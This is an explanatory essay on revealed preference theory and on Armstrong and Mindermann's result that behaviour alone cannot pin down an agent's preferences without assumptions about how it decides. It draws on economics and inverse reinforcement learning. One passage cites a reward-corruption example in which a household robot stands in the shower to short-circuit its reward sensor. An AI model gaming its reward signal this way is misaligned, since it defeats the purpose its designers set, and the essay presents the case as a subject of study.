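# Can Choices Show What People Want? Impossibility Results for Preference Inference and the Debate on Revealed Preference

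## How a preference is read from a choice

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose. A shopper who picks oranges over apples at the same price presumably likes oranges better, and an economist who watches her for long enough can try to work out her whole ranking of groceries without asking her anything. The American economist Paul Samuelson started the theory in 1938. Economists now use it to test whether people buy consistently, to predict what they will buy next, and to judge whether a policy leaves them better off. Since about 2000, AI researchers have worked on a similar problem called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer a person's goals from her behaviour.

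People make mistakes, so their choices reflect errors as well as preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is compatible with any preferences, unless the observer assumes something about how that person turns wants into actions. Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices. The proof and this debate both rely on a few definitions, mostly from economics.

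### Choice functions, preferences and the weak axiom

The options form a finite collection, such as the dishes a restaurant might serve. A choice function assigns to each possible menu the one dish that a person picks from it. The function doesn't include her reasons.

A preference relation is a ranking of the options. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, give the two textbook requirements. The ranking must be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, even if they tie. It must also be transitive, so that if fish is at least as good as pasta and pasta is at least as good as salad, fish is at least as good as salad. A utility function gives each option a number, so that fish gets at least as high a number as pasta exactly when fish is at least as good. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 express the same ranking as 1, 10 and 1,000,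 and neither set measures pleasure.

A choice function comes from a ranking only if it satisfies the weak axiom, which says that a person who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available, indifference aside. Someone violates the axiom if she picks pasta from a menu of fish, pasta and salad, but picks fish when the kitchen runs out of salad. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states that if a choice function covers every menu, it satisfies the axiom if and only if there is a ranking under which the person always picks the top available option.

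Someone who chooses by a ranking obeys the axiom, because the best dish on a long menu is still the best after others drop out. Conversely, if she obeys the axiom, we can build a ranking from her choices between pairs. Those choices would fail to form a ranking only if they went in a circle, such as fish over pasta, pasta over salad and salad over fish. But then whatever she picked from a menu of all three would be a dish she had rejected for one of the others when only those two were on offer, which breaks the axiom.

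Economists can call this ranking her behavioural preference, meaning that maximising it would reproduce her choices. Her mental preference is her own attitude to each dish compared with the others. Rubinstein and Salant point out that the standard approach in economics assumes that the two coincide. Without that assumption, an observer who sees her obey the axiom can conclude much less, namely that her final pick does not depend on how the dishes are offered. The diner who breaks the axiom gets pasta if the waiter reads out all three dishes, but fish if he first asks whether she wants salad and, when she declines, offers her the other two.

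### The shopper who contradicts herself

Shoppers usually choose a bundle of goods from everything they can afford rather than from a short menu, so their options depend on prices. If a shopper buys one bundle when another cost no more, she reveals a preference for the first over the second.

Suppose that on Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2. A shopper buys one apple and two pears, the bundle (1,2), for 1 + 4 = 5. Two apples and one pear, the bundle (2,1), would have cost 2 + 2 = 4. She could have afforded (2,1) with money left over, so buying (1,2) reveals that she prefers it to (2,1). On Tuesday the prices swap, and she buys (2,1) for 5 although (1,2) would have cost only 4, which reveals the opposite preference.

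No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can account for her choices on both days. On Monday she could have bought (2,1) and used the change to buy a little more of each fruit. If more is better and she chose well, (1,2) must therefore have strictly higher utility than (2,1). But her choice on Tuesday implies that (2,1) has strictly higher utility than (1,2).

The inference depends heavily on the condition that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles can buy anything without contradiction. The economist therefore has to assume that the shopper prefers more to less, since the receipts don't show it. The receipts also don't show why her choices conflict. She may have been careless,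 her tastes may have changed overnight, or she may take a high price as a sign of quality (on both days she buys more of the more expensive fruit).

### From Samuelson to Afriat

Samuelson wanted a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Blume and Easley). By the 1930s most theorists had stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction and worked instead with the rates at which a consumer would swap one good for another without feeling worse off. Samuelson thought that if nobody can know by introspection how utility behaves, nobody should trust introspection about those rates either. He based his theory on the weak axiom, a condition on prices and purchases alone.

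The axiom is slightly too weak. It compares bundles two at a time, and Hendrik Houthakker observed in 1950 that this guarantees a utility function of the usual kind only in the unrealistic case of two goods. To see how the guarantee can fail with three goods, let bundle A be two apples and a pear, B two pears and a plum, and C an apple and two plums, and suppose a shopper buys as follows.

| Prices of apple, pear, plum | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
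|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 3 | 8 | 7 | 9 | A |
| 3, 3, 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | B |
| 2, 3, 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 | C |

A consumer may reveal a preference for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. No two of her purchases contradict each other, because whenever she chose one bundle over another, she bought the other at prices that put the first out of reach. Yet no ranking of the bundles fits all three choices. Houthakker therefore extended the condition from pairs of purchases to chains of any length, which ruled out every such circle. This condition, the strong axiom, is equivalent to utility maximisation: a consumer whose demand obeys it buys exactly as if she were maximising a utility function. *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory* reports that the mathematician Jean Ville had proved the general result earlier and independently, in a single page that received little attention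 in the literature.

The revealed preference project began by discarding utility but ended by showing how to recover it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives much the same account of the history.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, point out that Samuelson and Houthakker assumed an observer who knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every price and income. Real observers have only a finite list of purchases. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which was published in a journal in 1967, proved that such a list fits a utility function that rises with quantity if and only if the list contains no circle with a strict step, meaning a step where the rejected bundle was strictly cheaper. He also showed how to construct the function.

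The recipe gives each purchase t a score u<sub>t</sub> and a positive weight λ<sub>t</sub>, which stands for how much an extra unit of money is worth to the shopper at that moment. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

u<sub>s</sub> ≤ u<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> × (cost of bundle s at prices t − amount spent at t).

Suitable numbers u<sub>t</sub> and λ<sub>t</sub> exist exactly when the list of purchases passes the test. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value, over all purchases t, of u<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> × (cost of x at the prices for purchase t − amount spent on purchase t).

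Try it on a more sensible shopper, who buys more of whatever is cheap. At prices (1,2) she buys (2,1) for 4, and at prices (2,1) she buys (1,2) for 4. Each time the other bundle would have cost 5, beyond her budget, so there is no contradiction. Set both scores to 0 and both weights to 1. For a apples and b pears the recipe gives

U(a,b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 4.

Both of her purchases score 0, and nothing she could afford on either day scores higher.

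But the numbers are not unique. The inequalities still hold if the second purchase's score is raised to 0.5, and the resulting function again makes both purchases optimal but now ranks (1,2) above (2,1). Giving the half point to the first purchase instead reverses the ranking. So even when a shopper is consistent and the economist assumes she is flawless at getting what she wants, her choices may not show which of the two purchases she likes better. More receipts would narrow that down, but the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found remains even when the observer already knows everything the person would do.

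### Three claims under one name

People who argue about "revealed preference" are often arguing about different things. Beck distinguishes between a research method, a claim about evidence and a claim about what preferences are.

The method grew out of Samuelson's paper. An economist records choices from some menus, fits a utility function to them, and uses it to predict choices from unobserved menus. This commits her to fairly little, so she can still believe that shoppers have rich inner lives, and she can interview them too.

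The stricter claim, about evidence, is that economists should consider only choices. Blume and Easley quote a forceful version from the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argue that once a theory's testable implications are known, "the non-choice evidence that motivated a novel theory becomes irrelevant". On this view, questionnaires and brain scans do not count as evidence in economics. A person can hold this view and still think that preferences are mental. Blume and Easley describe economists who accept that beliefs and desires exist but think that economists can learn about them only through choices. One old reason for thinking so is that people give unreliable accounts of their own motives.

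According to the strong form of revealed preference theory, preferences in economics are nothing more than patterns in choice. If that is right, an economist who says that the shopper prefers pears means only that the shopper would, in certain circumstances, choose them when the alternative was also available.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. If a fitted utility function predicts next month's sales well, the method has worked, but there may still be nothing in the shopper's head that corresponds to the function. A proof that people sometimes choose what they do not want would not make the sales forecast less accurate, as long as they keep making the same mistakes.

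### Mira in the cafeteria

In the cases so far, the observer knew what the options were. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, introduced a case where this is unclear. A cafeteria director notices that her customers take more of whatever comes earlier in the line. She has to put the food in some order, and any order she picks will affect what they eat.

In a simplified version, Mira eats in the cafeteria every day and takes one dessert. The options are always cake and fruit, both free and in plain view. She always takes whichever comes first.

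The order of the desserts is a frame, a feature of how options are presented that does not change the options themselves. Mira's menu is the same every day, but it does not determine her pick, so she has no choice function in the ordinary sense. An observer could treat "cake, standing first" and "cake, standing second" as different options, in which case Mira is consistent and prefers whatever stands first. Or he could ignore the order and note that she sometimes takes each dessert, which makes her look indifferent between them. Because an observer can usually see the order, Rubinstein and Salant recommend keeping it in the data and studying how people choose from lists. They mention a person who takes the first item that is good enough. Mira may be such a person if cake and fruit are both good enough for her.

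They also give an example of why an observer should be cautious. Someone receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the top one without reading either, because he prefers whichever file is on top. An observer could mistake this for a judgement about the candidates.

Armstrong and Mindermann separate what an agent wants from how it decides. A policy is a complete description of what an agent does in every situation. Mira's policy is to take cake when cake is first and fruit when fruit is first. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a numerical score. A planner is the rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the agent's competence and bias. One planner might always find the action with the best results, while another takes the nearest plate regardless of the scores. Classical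 theory assumes that the shopper's planner is always flawless, so economists had little need to name it.

Regret here means the value lost, according to a given reward function, by not acting in the best way. Suppose that fruit scores 1 for Mira and cake scores 0, whatever their order. If she takes the first dessert at two lunches, one with each order, she scores 1 out of a possible 2, so her regret is 1. If taking the first dessert scores 1 and taking the second scores 0, her regret over the same two lunches is 0. The measure also applies to people who act for her. Suppose a director decides that Mira wants cake and puts it first on both days. The regret is 0 if the guess is right and 2 if she wanted fruit.

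Mira may prefer fruit but forget about it when she reaches the cake first, or prefer cake but get distracted when she reaches the fruit first. She may also not care which she gets and take the closer one to save a few steps, or have no view about dessert until she is at the counter. The director, who has to decide what to put first tomorrow, would see the same lunches in every case. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, stress that it is easy to explain why such choices vary but much harder to say which of them, if any, is correct.

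## The proof that behaviour fits any preference

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows everything the cafeteria director could learn by studying Mira for longer, whether by swapping the desserts more often, charging for the cake or asking her what she likes. The observer knows Mira's whole policy, which covers situations that never come up and those in which someone manipulates or coerces her. The policy includes her answers to any question, because answering is something she does. The observer also knows the environment, meaning which situations can arise and how each action leads from one to the next.

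Mira can no longer surprise this observer. If he still cannot tell what she wants, more data will not help him.

He is looking for a planner p and a reward function R that together produce her policy π. The reward function's scores all lie between −1 and 1. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

### One equation, two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

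The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. For Mira, this planner is "take whichever dessert comes first". It reproduces her lunches exactly whether fruit scores 1 and cake −1 or the other way round.

The theorem's converse is true almost by definition. If a planner can produce the policy, some reward function will make it do so. Her behaviour therefore rules out some planners, such as one that always takes the second dessert, but no reward functions.

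Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and readers may find it unsatisfying because nobody seriously believes in a planner that ignores what the person wants. But an observer who rejects this planner is relying on a belief about how people decide. He did not get that belief from Mira's behaviour, which the planner reproduces perfectly, and watching other people does not supply it either, because the theorem also applies to them.

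Probabilities do not get him out of this. To work out how likely it is that Mira wants fruit, he needs to know how likely a fruit lover is to behave as she does, and that depends on how common each planner is:

P(π | R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) × P(p).

The left side is undefined without the last term, the probabilities of the planners. If he thinks that one in ten fruit lovers and one in ten cake lovers always take the first dessert, he can't learn from Mira's policy which dessert she prefers. If he thinks fruit lovers are twice as likely to have this habit, her policy doubles the odds that she prefers fruit, but the factor of two comes from his own assumption.

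### Five accounts of Mira

Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs mechanically from the policy. These degenerate pairs reproduce the behaviour but are not believable descriptions of wants or mistakes.

One pair combines the indifferent planner, which outputs the policy whatever the reward function, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate score, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The remaining pair reverses the signs, so Mira's actual choices score −1 and an anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate score.

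Reversing the signs works on any pair. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every score and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Flipping the signs twice restores the original scores, so −p(−R) = p(R). Therefore, if the pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour, so is (−p, −R), in which the person wants the exact opposite and pursues it exactly backwards.

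Someone might believe either of two further accounts. In both, Mira's weakness is that she is drawn to the front of the line, so her planner adds 1.5 to the score of whichever dessert comes first and then picks the one with the higher total. She loves fruit in one account and cake in the other. The table covers two lunches, one with each dessert in front.

| Account of Mira | Planner | Scores when cake is first | Scores when fruit is first | Regret over both lunches |
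|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | Indifferent: takes the first dessert regardless | cake 0, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit 0 | 0 |
| Wants whatever she does | Greedy: takes the highest score | cake 1, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit 1 | 0 |
| Wants the opposite of whatever she does | Anti-greedy: takes the lowest score | cake −1, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit −1 | 2 |
| Fruit lover | Adds 1.5 to the first dessert | cake 0, fruit 1 | cake 0, fruit 1 | 1 |
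| Cake lover | Adds 1.5 to the first dessert | cake 1, fruit 0 | cake 1, fruit 0 | 1 |

All five take cake when cake is first and fruit when fruit is first. When cake is first, the fruit lover compares 0 + 1.5 for the cake with 1 for the fruit and takes the cake. When fruit is first, she compares 1 + 1.5 for the fruit with 0 for the cake and takes the fruit. The cake lover's sums are the same with the desserts swapped.

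The regret column shows how irrational Mira is on each account. Her two lunches are the same throughout, but depending on the account, she is never wrong, always wrong, or wrong half the time.

The director still has to put something first. He should put the fruit first if Mira is a fruit lover and the cake first if she is a cake lover, and both accounts are believable. On the three degenerate accounts, which nobody believes, the order makes no difference because her score at each lunch is the same either way (0, 1 or −1, depending on the account). He might hope that a general preference for simple explanations would at least rule out the degenerate accounts. The second half of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper examines whether it would.

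### How badly a helper can do

Suppose a colleague offers to fetch Mira one dessert. If he brings cake, the worst case is that cake scores −1 and fruit scores 1, which gives a regret of 2. If he brings fruit, the worst case is the reverse, with the same regret. If he tosses a coin, his expected regret is 1 in either case. No other odds can lower the worst-case expected regret, because if he brings cake with probability q, his expected regret is 2q in the first case and 2(1 − q) in the second, and at least one of these is always 1 or more.

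Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it numerical rewards, and Everitt and colleagues study what happens when the rewards the program receives may be wrong. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. They prove that if the true rewards and the errors could both be anything, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible.

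The proof pairs each world the robot might be in with a mirror world. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the sensor's errors change to compensate, so the robot observes exactly the same things and acts the same way. If it earns G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the most and m the least that any policy could earn in the original world. The most any policy could earn in the mirror world is then t − m. The robot's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

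The same argument applies to preferences, with the planner in place of the faulty sensor. People's behaviour is a distorted signal of what they want, and if the distortion could be anything, the signal carries no information. This step is so short that one anonymous reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, for the 2018 NeurIPS machine learning conference, saw little novelty in it and advised them to emphasise their results about simplicity more. The reviewer seems right that the mathematics has little novelty.

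The bound means that a colleague who has memorised Mira's entire policy can guarantee her no better result than a stranger who flips a coin. It treats every reward function as possible, so it doesn't predict how badly helpers do in practice. A helper who makes a correct assumption about her can do much better. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem is not surprising and take it as a reason to spell out how the observed reward relates to the true one.

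Even a modest assumption about someone's preferences can limit regret. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend choosing whatever performs best under the worst-case reward function among those that fit the evidence. Similarly, suppose Mira's colleague knows that she does not prefer cake by more than 0.5. He can then bring fruit four times out of five, which keeps his expected regret to 0.4 at most. He would need another source for this knowledge, because the theorem shows that he cannot get it by watching her eat.

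### Ambiguities that more watching can cure

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew from the start that behaviour does not uniquely determine a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed agent acts optimally, but still found that many reward functions fit its behaviour. They suggested rules of thumb for choosing one, such as preferring the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

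Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted these ambiguities into two kinds. One is representational ambiguity, which is mostly a matter of units. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which policy is best, so scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same wants as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also include in this kind the constant reward function, which no experiment can exclude, just as no list of purchases can exclude a constant utility function.

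Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has not seen enough behaviour. For example, an agent might always walk through a maze to square x by the shortest route. It may like only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which it passes on the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls. In Amin and Singh's example, the observer discovers that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

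They prove that an observer who can design any environment can find an optimal agent's reward function to any precision, apart from its units and the special case of an agent with no preferences. First he makes the agent choose between pairs of states until he has found its best and its worst. Then, for each remaining state, he offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and he adjusts the odds to find the point where the agent switches. Each round halves the uncertainty, and he can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. A single environment can be far less informative. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with rewards of up to 10, on average the best method that used only one maze was still off by more than 5 on its worst square.

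The director could try something similar by putting the desserts on a round table, where neither comes first, and seeing what Mira takes. If she takes the fruit, most people would conclude that she likes fruit better and that the line was distracting her. That is sensible, but it assumes that people choose well when nothing distracts them. Her choice would fit equally well if she preferred cake but chose badly at round tables. Amin and Singh's procedure works because their agent never makes mistakes, so every choice is reliable evidence about its rewards.

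Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a further kind of ambiguity, which comes from irrationality. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove it. A mistake about units, such as taking 1, 2, 3, 4 for 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, does not stop an observer from helping the agent perfectly well. Ambiguity from irrationality is more serious because the observer may mistake a cake lover for a fruit lover and so fail to help.

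### When the observer knows the planner

Theorem 1 depends on the planner being unspecified. Most work in the field specifies the planner in advance and has shown fairly precisely how much ambiguity then remains.

Suppose the director knows that Mira adds 1.5 to the first dessert. He can now infer from her lunches that she does not prefer either dessert by more than 1.5, because she would take a dessert she preferred by more than that even from second place. He still does not know which one she prefers.

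The observer would learn more from a diner who chooses noisily, taking better options more often but not always taking the best. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyses such agents and assumes the observer knows λ, a number that sets how random their choices are. When a choice has no later consequences, the reward for each option is λ times the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing it, plus a constant that is the same for every option. If a diner takes fruit three times out of four, its reward is therefore higher than the other option's by λ × ln 3, or about 1.1 if λ is 1. If the observer's value for λ is wrong by a factor of two, so is his estimate of this gap.

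Most choices do have later consequences, and then the observer cannot tell whether the agent likes an action for its own sake or for where it leads. Cao and colleagues prove that he can assign any values v he likes to the situations, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy:

reward for action a in situation s = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the situations that may follow).

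Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent cares about the future. With n situations and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one value of v for each situation. An observer who can also watch the agent under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can recover the rewards up to a constant.

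Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask when the remaining ambiguity matters. They group together all the reward functions that would generate the same data. If every function in a group gives the same result in the intended use, the observer can pick any of them. For example, potential shaping gives an agent a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. This never changes which policies are optimal, so an observer who only wants to compute an optimal policy can ignore it.

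Whether we need to choose between the two believable accounts of Mira, which share a planner, depends on how we use them. To predict what she will take from the line at lunch tomorrow, we can treat her as either a fruit lover or a cake lover. The director has to settle which she is, because he wants to know which order is better for her.

Later papers extend the analysis to more complicated agents. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers agents who do not discount the future at a constant rate. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers agents who respond to one another. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of their policies may be unable to recover the exact reward function, so the goal is instead to find one that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour.

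Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, he can at best learn which option is best for her. He cannot count on learning how much better it is or how she ranks the rest. If he makes a stronger assumption about the planner, namely that she chooses noisily and that her estimates of her own rewards converge on the true ones fast enough, he can estimate the score of every option.

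Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make the same trade in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They learn from several imperfect people at once without modelling how any of them decides. Instead, someone states in advance how far, at most, each person's behaviour could fall short of the best, and the method keeps only the reward functions that respect all these limits. The set of candidates can only shrink as people are added. If the stated limits are true and further conditions hold, it closes in on the right reward function.

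If we assume that Mira loses at most half a point over two lunches, we rule out both believable accounts in the table and the one in which she always fails. This leaves the account in which she wants nothing and the one in which she wants whatever she does. If we raise the limit to one point, the fruit-lover and cake-lover accounts both return. Kim and colleagues also find that constant reward functions remain in their candidate set, and they add criteria to deal with them.

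An observer who assumes a particular planner can also assume the wrong one. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a ship's captain who values port A at 10, port B at 5, port C at 1 and shark-infested water at −100. The route to A leaves little room for error. The captain is under mental strain and knows he may make a mistake, so he takes a more forgiving route to B. An observer who assumes the captain is flawless will reject the true reward function, even after watching unlimited voyages, because a flawless captain with those values would have gone to A.

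Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that some error of this kind is unavoidable, since avoiding it would take a full account of how human preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They therefore calculate how far the real planner can depart from each standard model before the inferred rewards become inaccurate. An observer has to assume something about the planner to rule out any reward function, but may rule out the true one by assuming too much.

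### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of a well-known problem in moral philosophy. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that statements about what is never imply, by themselves, a conclusion about what ought to be. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the policy is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought", and connecting them requires an assumption about the planner. They call such assumptions about wants or rationality "normative assumptions" because observation alone cannot supply them. People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions.

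The comparison works better for mistakes than for wants. Someone who calls Mira's cake a mistake means that she ought to have taken the fruit, at least by her own standards, and no record of her lunches contains that "ought". But whether she wants fruit seems to be an ordinary factual question about her. If so, the observer is more like a doctor whose patient has one of two diseases, with symptoms that fit both.

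Theorem 1 does not favour either reading, since the mathematics is the same whether the reward function describes a fact or a standard. The theorem also concerns only behaviour, so other evidence, for instance from inside Mira's head, might still show what she wants.

### What stays predictable

The observer can still predict Mira's lunches from her policy without mentioning what she wants. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who uses inverse reinforcement learning to copy an agent's behaviour doesn't particularly need to know the agent's true intentions. Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that people usually use the methods for copying, and that they work well enough despite the ambiguity. That is a reasonable defence of the methods as tools for imitation, but the director is not trying to imitate Mira.

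The observer can predict behaviour reliably here only because they know the whole policy. Real observers see a few situations and guess the rest from a theory of what the person wants. A director who has seen only the dessert line needs such a theory to predict what the person would do at the round table, because the fruit lover and the cake lover would act differently there.

Knowing the goal does not always solve this either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume an AI system that always picks what it believes is best, and an observer who knows its goal. In their example, the system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects, and it has learned exactly what each treatment does to its usual patients. It then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot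 and colleagues construct two causal models of the disease that fit all observations so far but imply opposite treatments for the new patients. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, so he cannot predict what it will prescribe. In other cases he can rule out some decisions, which is generally easier if the new condition (here, blood pressure at that level) was already common among the patients he watched it treat.

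## Whether preferring simpler explanations solves the problem

The theorem that behaviour fits any reward function resembles the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning, which concern what someone can learn from data if she favours no hypothesis at the start. Suppose a machine has ten buttons, each of which lights a red or a green lamp, and the first seven all light green. Eight hypotheses about the other three buttons still fit, and button eight lights green in four of them. Someone who gives every hypothesis equal weight has therefore learned nothing about button eight. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes more generally that useful inference requires favouring some hypotheses from the start, and adds that the theory gives no guidance on which.

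Most people would bet on green anyway, because "always green" is a simpler rule than "green seven times, then red". In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, the first version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accept that preferring simple hypotheses gets around most no-free-lunch theorems in this way. They argue that it fails for someone like the cafeteria director, who wants to know what Mira prefers.

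### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, since one line of code prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can output them.

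Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe how Ray Solomonoff combined program length with Bayesian reasoning in the 1960s. His method keeps every hypothesis that fits the data but gives longer ones less initial weight. Roughly, each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes when discussing AI systems that reason this way.

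The director could write each account of Mira as a program and favour the shortest. The fruit-lover program must contain a score for each dessert, the bonus of 1.5 for coming first, and an instruction to compare the totals. If she wants nothing, the program contains only "take the first dessert" and a reward function of zero. Simplicity therefore favours a degenerate account of Mira. She is a toy example, though, and real people's behaviour is more complex than hers.

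### Degenerate pairs are nearly as short as possible

The length of a program depends on the programming language. If a language had a one-letter command for the planner-reward pair that a sensible observer would choose, that pair would be the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside by requiring that a few basic operations be easy to express:

- apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy;
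- turn a policy into the planner that always outputs it;
- turn a policy into the reward function that rewards only what the policy does;
- attach the zero reward function to a planner;
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function;
- flip the signs of both the planner and the reward function.

A short chain of these operations converts any compatible pair into any of the three degenerate ones. For example, an observer can apply the planner to the reward function, turn the resulting policy into a planner that always outputs it, and pair that planner with the zero reward function. A language is c-reasonable if neither these conversions nor a sign flip lengthens the shortest program for a pair by more than c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small, but leave "small" to intuition.

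Their Proposition 7 is that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. They prove this by converting the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is, into each degenerate pair, which adds at most c bits. If the shortest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 100, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,100 bits.

This doesn't establish that a degenerate pair is the simplest. Suppose Omar always picks the sweetest dessert from any menu drawn from a list of a hundred. There are more than a million trillion trillion such menus, so nobody could write out all his choices, but the rule "score each dessert by its sweetness and take the highest" covers them all. This short program is also a believable planner-reward pair. To say instead that Omar wants nothing, we have to put the same rule inside his planner and add an instruction to ignore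 the reward function. That instruction makes the degenerate pair slightly more complex than the believable one, though the two are still as close in complexity as Proposition 7 requires.

### A pair and its opposite

If bitterness is the exact opposite of sweetness, Omar's choices also fit the explanation that he loves bitter desserts and always picks the one he likes least. By Proposition 8, the complexities of a pair and its negation differ by at most c, because flipping the signs adds at most c bits, and so does flipping them back.

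This result is more worrying for a helper than Proposition 7. If Omar has a sweet tooth and a friend believes the opposite story, the friend will always bring him the worst dessert on the list. The result also holds for every compatible pair, including the believable one, so it doesn't depend on whether degenerate pairs are simpler.

Both propositions limit how far apart two programs can be in length, but neither shows which is shorter, and even a small difference can matter. If the sweet-tooth story is ten bits shorter, it starts with odds of 1,024 to 1. When two hypotheses make different predictions, enough data will overturn such odds, but Omar's two stories predict exactly the same choices, so the odds never change. An observer who took these weights literally would be more than 99.9% sure that Omar likes sweet things. Showing that two programs are "within a constant" of each other therefore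 doesn't by itself defeat Occam's razor. One anonymous reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper also worried that the constant might be large, because a single number has to cover all the operations at once, and asked for an upper bound.

These odds, however, depend on the programming language. If a language has built-in commands for "highest" and "sweetness", the sweet-tooth story is shorter. If the commands are for "lowest" and "bitterness" instead, the shortest program picks the dessert with the lowest bitterness score, which describes a man who wants bitter food and always fails to get it. Both languages can be c-reasonable. Most of us would call the second one perverse, but we would be relying on what we already believe about people, since Omar's choices don't favour either language.

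The colleague who fetched Mira's dessert could not guarantee her a better result than a coin toss, and *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for any procedure that uses only past records. A rule that always picks the simpler explanation is always right if that explanation is true and always wrong if the opposite is true. The rule helps the observer only if the simpler explanation is true more often than its opposite.

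### Whether simpler stories are more often true

Recent work on Occam's razor gives little reason to think that preferring simpler explanations solves the problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, under any definition of simplicity. It traces the case for simplicity in machine learning to practical concerns, such as how much computation a method needs and how well it predicts new data.

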